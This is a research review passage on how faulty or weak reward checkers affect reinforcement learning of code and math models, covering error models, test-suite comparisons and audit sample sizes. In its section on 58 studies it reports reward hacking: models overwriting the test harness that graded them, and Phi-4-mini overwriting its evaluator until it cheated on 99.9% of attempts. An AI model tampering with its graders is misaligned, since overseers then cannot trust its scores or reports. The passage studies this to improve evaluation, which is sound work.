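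Ray also built a faulty checker for code but didn't optimize against it. It accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs, partly because it treated printing the expected text as a pass. Requiring the function to return the right value cut this to 26, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero.

### Random and systematic errors

Many earlier studies reached a more reassuring conclusion about faulty rewards because they modelled the errors as random. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right, while a systematic error depends on something in the answer, such as a word or a missing edge case. Test suites make systematic errors, since the same wrong program passes the same tests every time, apart from occasional differences in timing.

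The mathematics of random errors is simple. Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers at rate f and correct ones at rate t. Wrong answers then earn an average reward of f and correct ones t. Subtracting the group's average leaves only the difference,

J = t − f

A checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has J = 0.7, so in the simplest theoretical model of training, learning goes in the right direction at about 70% of its normal speed. When J is 0 the trained model learns nothing, and when J is negative it gets worse.

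Experiments roughly agree with this. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped. Without the flips, it reached 75.9%. This tolerance has limits: another model collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were flipped. The type of error also matters. In an experiment on code with J held at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives, 14.6 when most were false positives, and 20.8 with a sound checker.

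The calculation assumes that f and t stay fixed, but when the errors are systematic, at least one of them changes during training. With the tolerance for near misses, t stayed at 1 while f rose towards 1, so J fell almost to 0 and learning stopped. Measuring J before training would not have revealed the problem.

Systematic false negatives are less dangerous because training moves a model away from outputs that the checker wrongly rejects. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved, though later than usual. Training also moves a model towards outputs that the checker wrongly accepts, so it tends to reduce false negatives and increase false positives.

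### What 58 studies have in common

Gupta and Joshi reach the same view in their review of the field. They argue that an error's rate matters less than whether a policy can find and reproduce it. Random errors mostly slow training, while errors that the policy can trigger cause plateaus or collapse, sometimes even when the initial error rate is low.

A policy can exploit a flaw in its grading only if it can write the exploit. In one experiment, models could overwrite the test harness that graded them, but only two of eight learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. In another, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, tried to overwrite its evaluator and failed, went back to honest attempts for a while, and then succeeded in overwriting it. By the end it was cheating on 99.9% of attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. Cheating emerged most readily when honest attempts seldom earned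 a reward, as the reweighting calculation would predict.

Accuracy on a fixed set of answers predicted little about these outcomes. One answer checker was far more accurate than a standard rule-based one on a fixed set, but using it as the reward added only 0.8 points. A scoring model had resisted direct attacks, but a policy trained against it learned to exploit it. Accuracy is still a rough guide. In one study, training with judges that were right at most 81% of the time made a policy worse, and training with judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it.

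The evidence behind these conclusions is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Most used mathematics, and few of the models exceeded 32 billion parameters. The reliance on Qwen matters because its models can improve even when the reward is meaningless. In one experiment, random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while models from other families gained little or got worse. The causes are disputed. One possibility is that the model had already seen the benchmark, since it could complete more than half of the problems when given the first 60% of each. A higher score after training is therefore weak evidence that the reward was sound.

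### Contest problems with better tests

Two of the test-writing projects described earlier each trained one copy of a model on its new tests and another on older ones. Both measured the results on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems.

*CodeContests+* trained Qwen2.5-32B on the problems where the paper's new tests had scored well when checked against human submissions. A program earned +1 if it passed every test and −1 if it failed any.

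| LiveCodeBench problems | Trained on the original tests | Trained on the new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| Medium | 78.6% | 81.2% |
| Hard | 32.9% | 34.0% |

Training on the new tests gave better results at every level, but the gains are small, and the published table has no error bars. The gains also can't be attributed to fewer false positives, because the original tests also reject nearly every correct program on many problems. If many of those problems were in the training set, the copy trained on the original tests earned almost no reward on them, even for a perfect solution. The team also chose the problems by how well the new tests did on them, which favours the new tests.

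He and colleagues compared their tests with those of TACO, a dataset whose test inputs a language model wrote directly. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems that have both sets of tests, and evaluated it on 105 problems. The table shows how often a single attempt solved a problem, and how often at least one of ten attempts did.

| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
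| Trained on TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained on He and colleagues' tests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

With one attempt, the two trained models differ by 2.5 points, equivalent to between two and three problems. With ten attempts they differ by eight problems (68 against 60), but that gap could also be due to chance. For example, if one model solved 14 problems that the other missed, and missed six that the other solved, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 12% of the time.

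Another experiment from the same team gives an idea of how noisy the benchmark scores are. They fine-tuned three versions of the untrained model, each on about 5,000 of its own solutions. One version used solutions their tests had labelled correct, another used solutions labelled wrong, and the third used a random sample. The third version should have scored between the other two. With one attempt, it scored lowest, at 32.8%, compared with 34.0% for the version trained on wrong solutions and 36.0% for the one trained on correct solutions. Differences of a point or two on this benchmark evidently don't mean much.

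The comparison with TACO also mixes two kinds of error. TACO's tests rejected 21% to 25% of the correct programs that three language models wrote, while He and colleagues' tests rejected 4% to 8%. The new tests also accepted fewer wrong programs, so either change could have produced the gain. Neither project reports how many of the programs rewarded in training were wrong, which a false-positive rate is supposed to predict.

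### The same tasks with weak and strong tests

To isolate the effect of weak tests, Zhang trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP tasks with the original tests, and another on the same tasks with only the much larger extended set. Each version had five training runs of 400 steps, and the random seeds, settings and computing budget were the same for both. Zhang registered the main questions and the criteria for answering them before collecting the data.

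The copy with the weak tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. On 292 held-out tasks scored with extended tests, it scored 0.20 points lower than the other copy. The upper confidence limit on that gap was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had chosen in advance. Two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta, also stayed within the margin.

So the weak tests inflated the reward without measurably harming the model's skill. But the 1.5-point margin is wide, because training raised the held-out scores by only 1.6 to 2.9 points. A loss of 1.5 points would have erased at least half of that gain, and even a loss of 0.75 points, the stricter limit, would have erased a quarter or more. Weak tests could do more harm in longer training that taught the models more.

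The extended tests aren't fully accurate either, because about half of the programs that only they rejected were correct. The experiment therefore compares a suite that rewards some wrong programs with one that denies reward to some correct programs, and the effects of these errors may partly cancel.

Zhang's data also help explain why the wrong programs didn't spread. In 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the extended tests, so the update favoured only wrong programs. But these programs had little in common that the model could learn to repeat. On the task with the largest persistent gap, the 55 wrong programs that earned reward were all different and looked like honest attempts with bugs. The untrained models already made the same errors. On 9 of 11 persistent gaps, the characteristic wrong output was at least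 as common among the untrained models' accepted programs as among the trained models'.

In the reweighting calculation, a shortcut becomes more common because it passes the tests more often than honest attempts do. A model that tries to solve the task but makes a mistake the tests miss earns the same reward as one that succeeds, so training does not push it towards the mistake. The result would probably differ where the model can reach the grader, as Phi-4-mini could.

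### Re-judging accepted programs throughout training

Zhang's study comes closest to directly measuring how often the tests accept wrong programs during training, because it re-ran the accepted programs from the whole of training on the stronger tests. The share that failed was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The audit before training found 15.3%, so in this case a sample from the untrained model predicted the later rates well.

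These figures count every program that failed the extended tests as wrong, so Zhang classified all 2,821 of them from the main model's runs. Under the first rules, 69% were really wrong. As Zhang found more faults in the extended tests and excluded the programs rejected because of them, the share fell to 60% and then to the 48% given earlier. At 48%, about 7% of the programs that the original tests accepted were wrong. The model's programs passed the original tests about 59% of the time, so if those tests rejected no correct programs, their false-positive rate during training was about 9%. Both figures would be higher if some wrong programs passed both suites.

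The share of accepted programs that are wrong also depends on how many correct programs the model writes. In the longer runs with Meta's model, this share fell because the model solved more tasks, so a study should also report the false-positive rate.

Nobody has yet published this kind of measurement for the cases that matter most. Zhang's models were small and wrote short functions. The experiment with Meta's model would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time in the longer runs. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of agents working on repositories. The checks on SWE-smith and R2E-Gym described earlier used patches that developers had already collected as training data, so they can't show whether the share of wrong patches rises as a model learns from the tests.

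A researcher would have to judge about 430 accepted programs at each of two points in training to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share that are wrong. Programs for the same problem tend to exploit the same gap in the tests, so the real number is higher, and the sample should cover many problems. Measurement should also start early, because the arithmetic checker's false-positive rate had reached nearly 1 after a tenth of the run.

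Training already produces the programs, so most of the work is labelling them. Stronger tests can provide the first labels, as they did for Zhang, but people would still have to review random samples of both the programs that fail those tests and the programs that pass.
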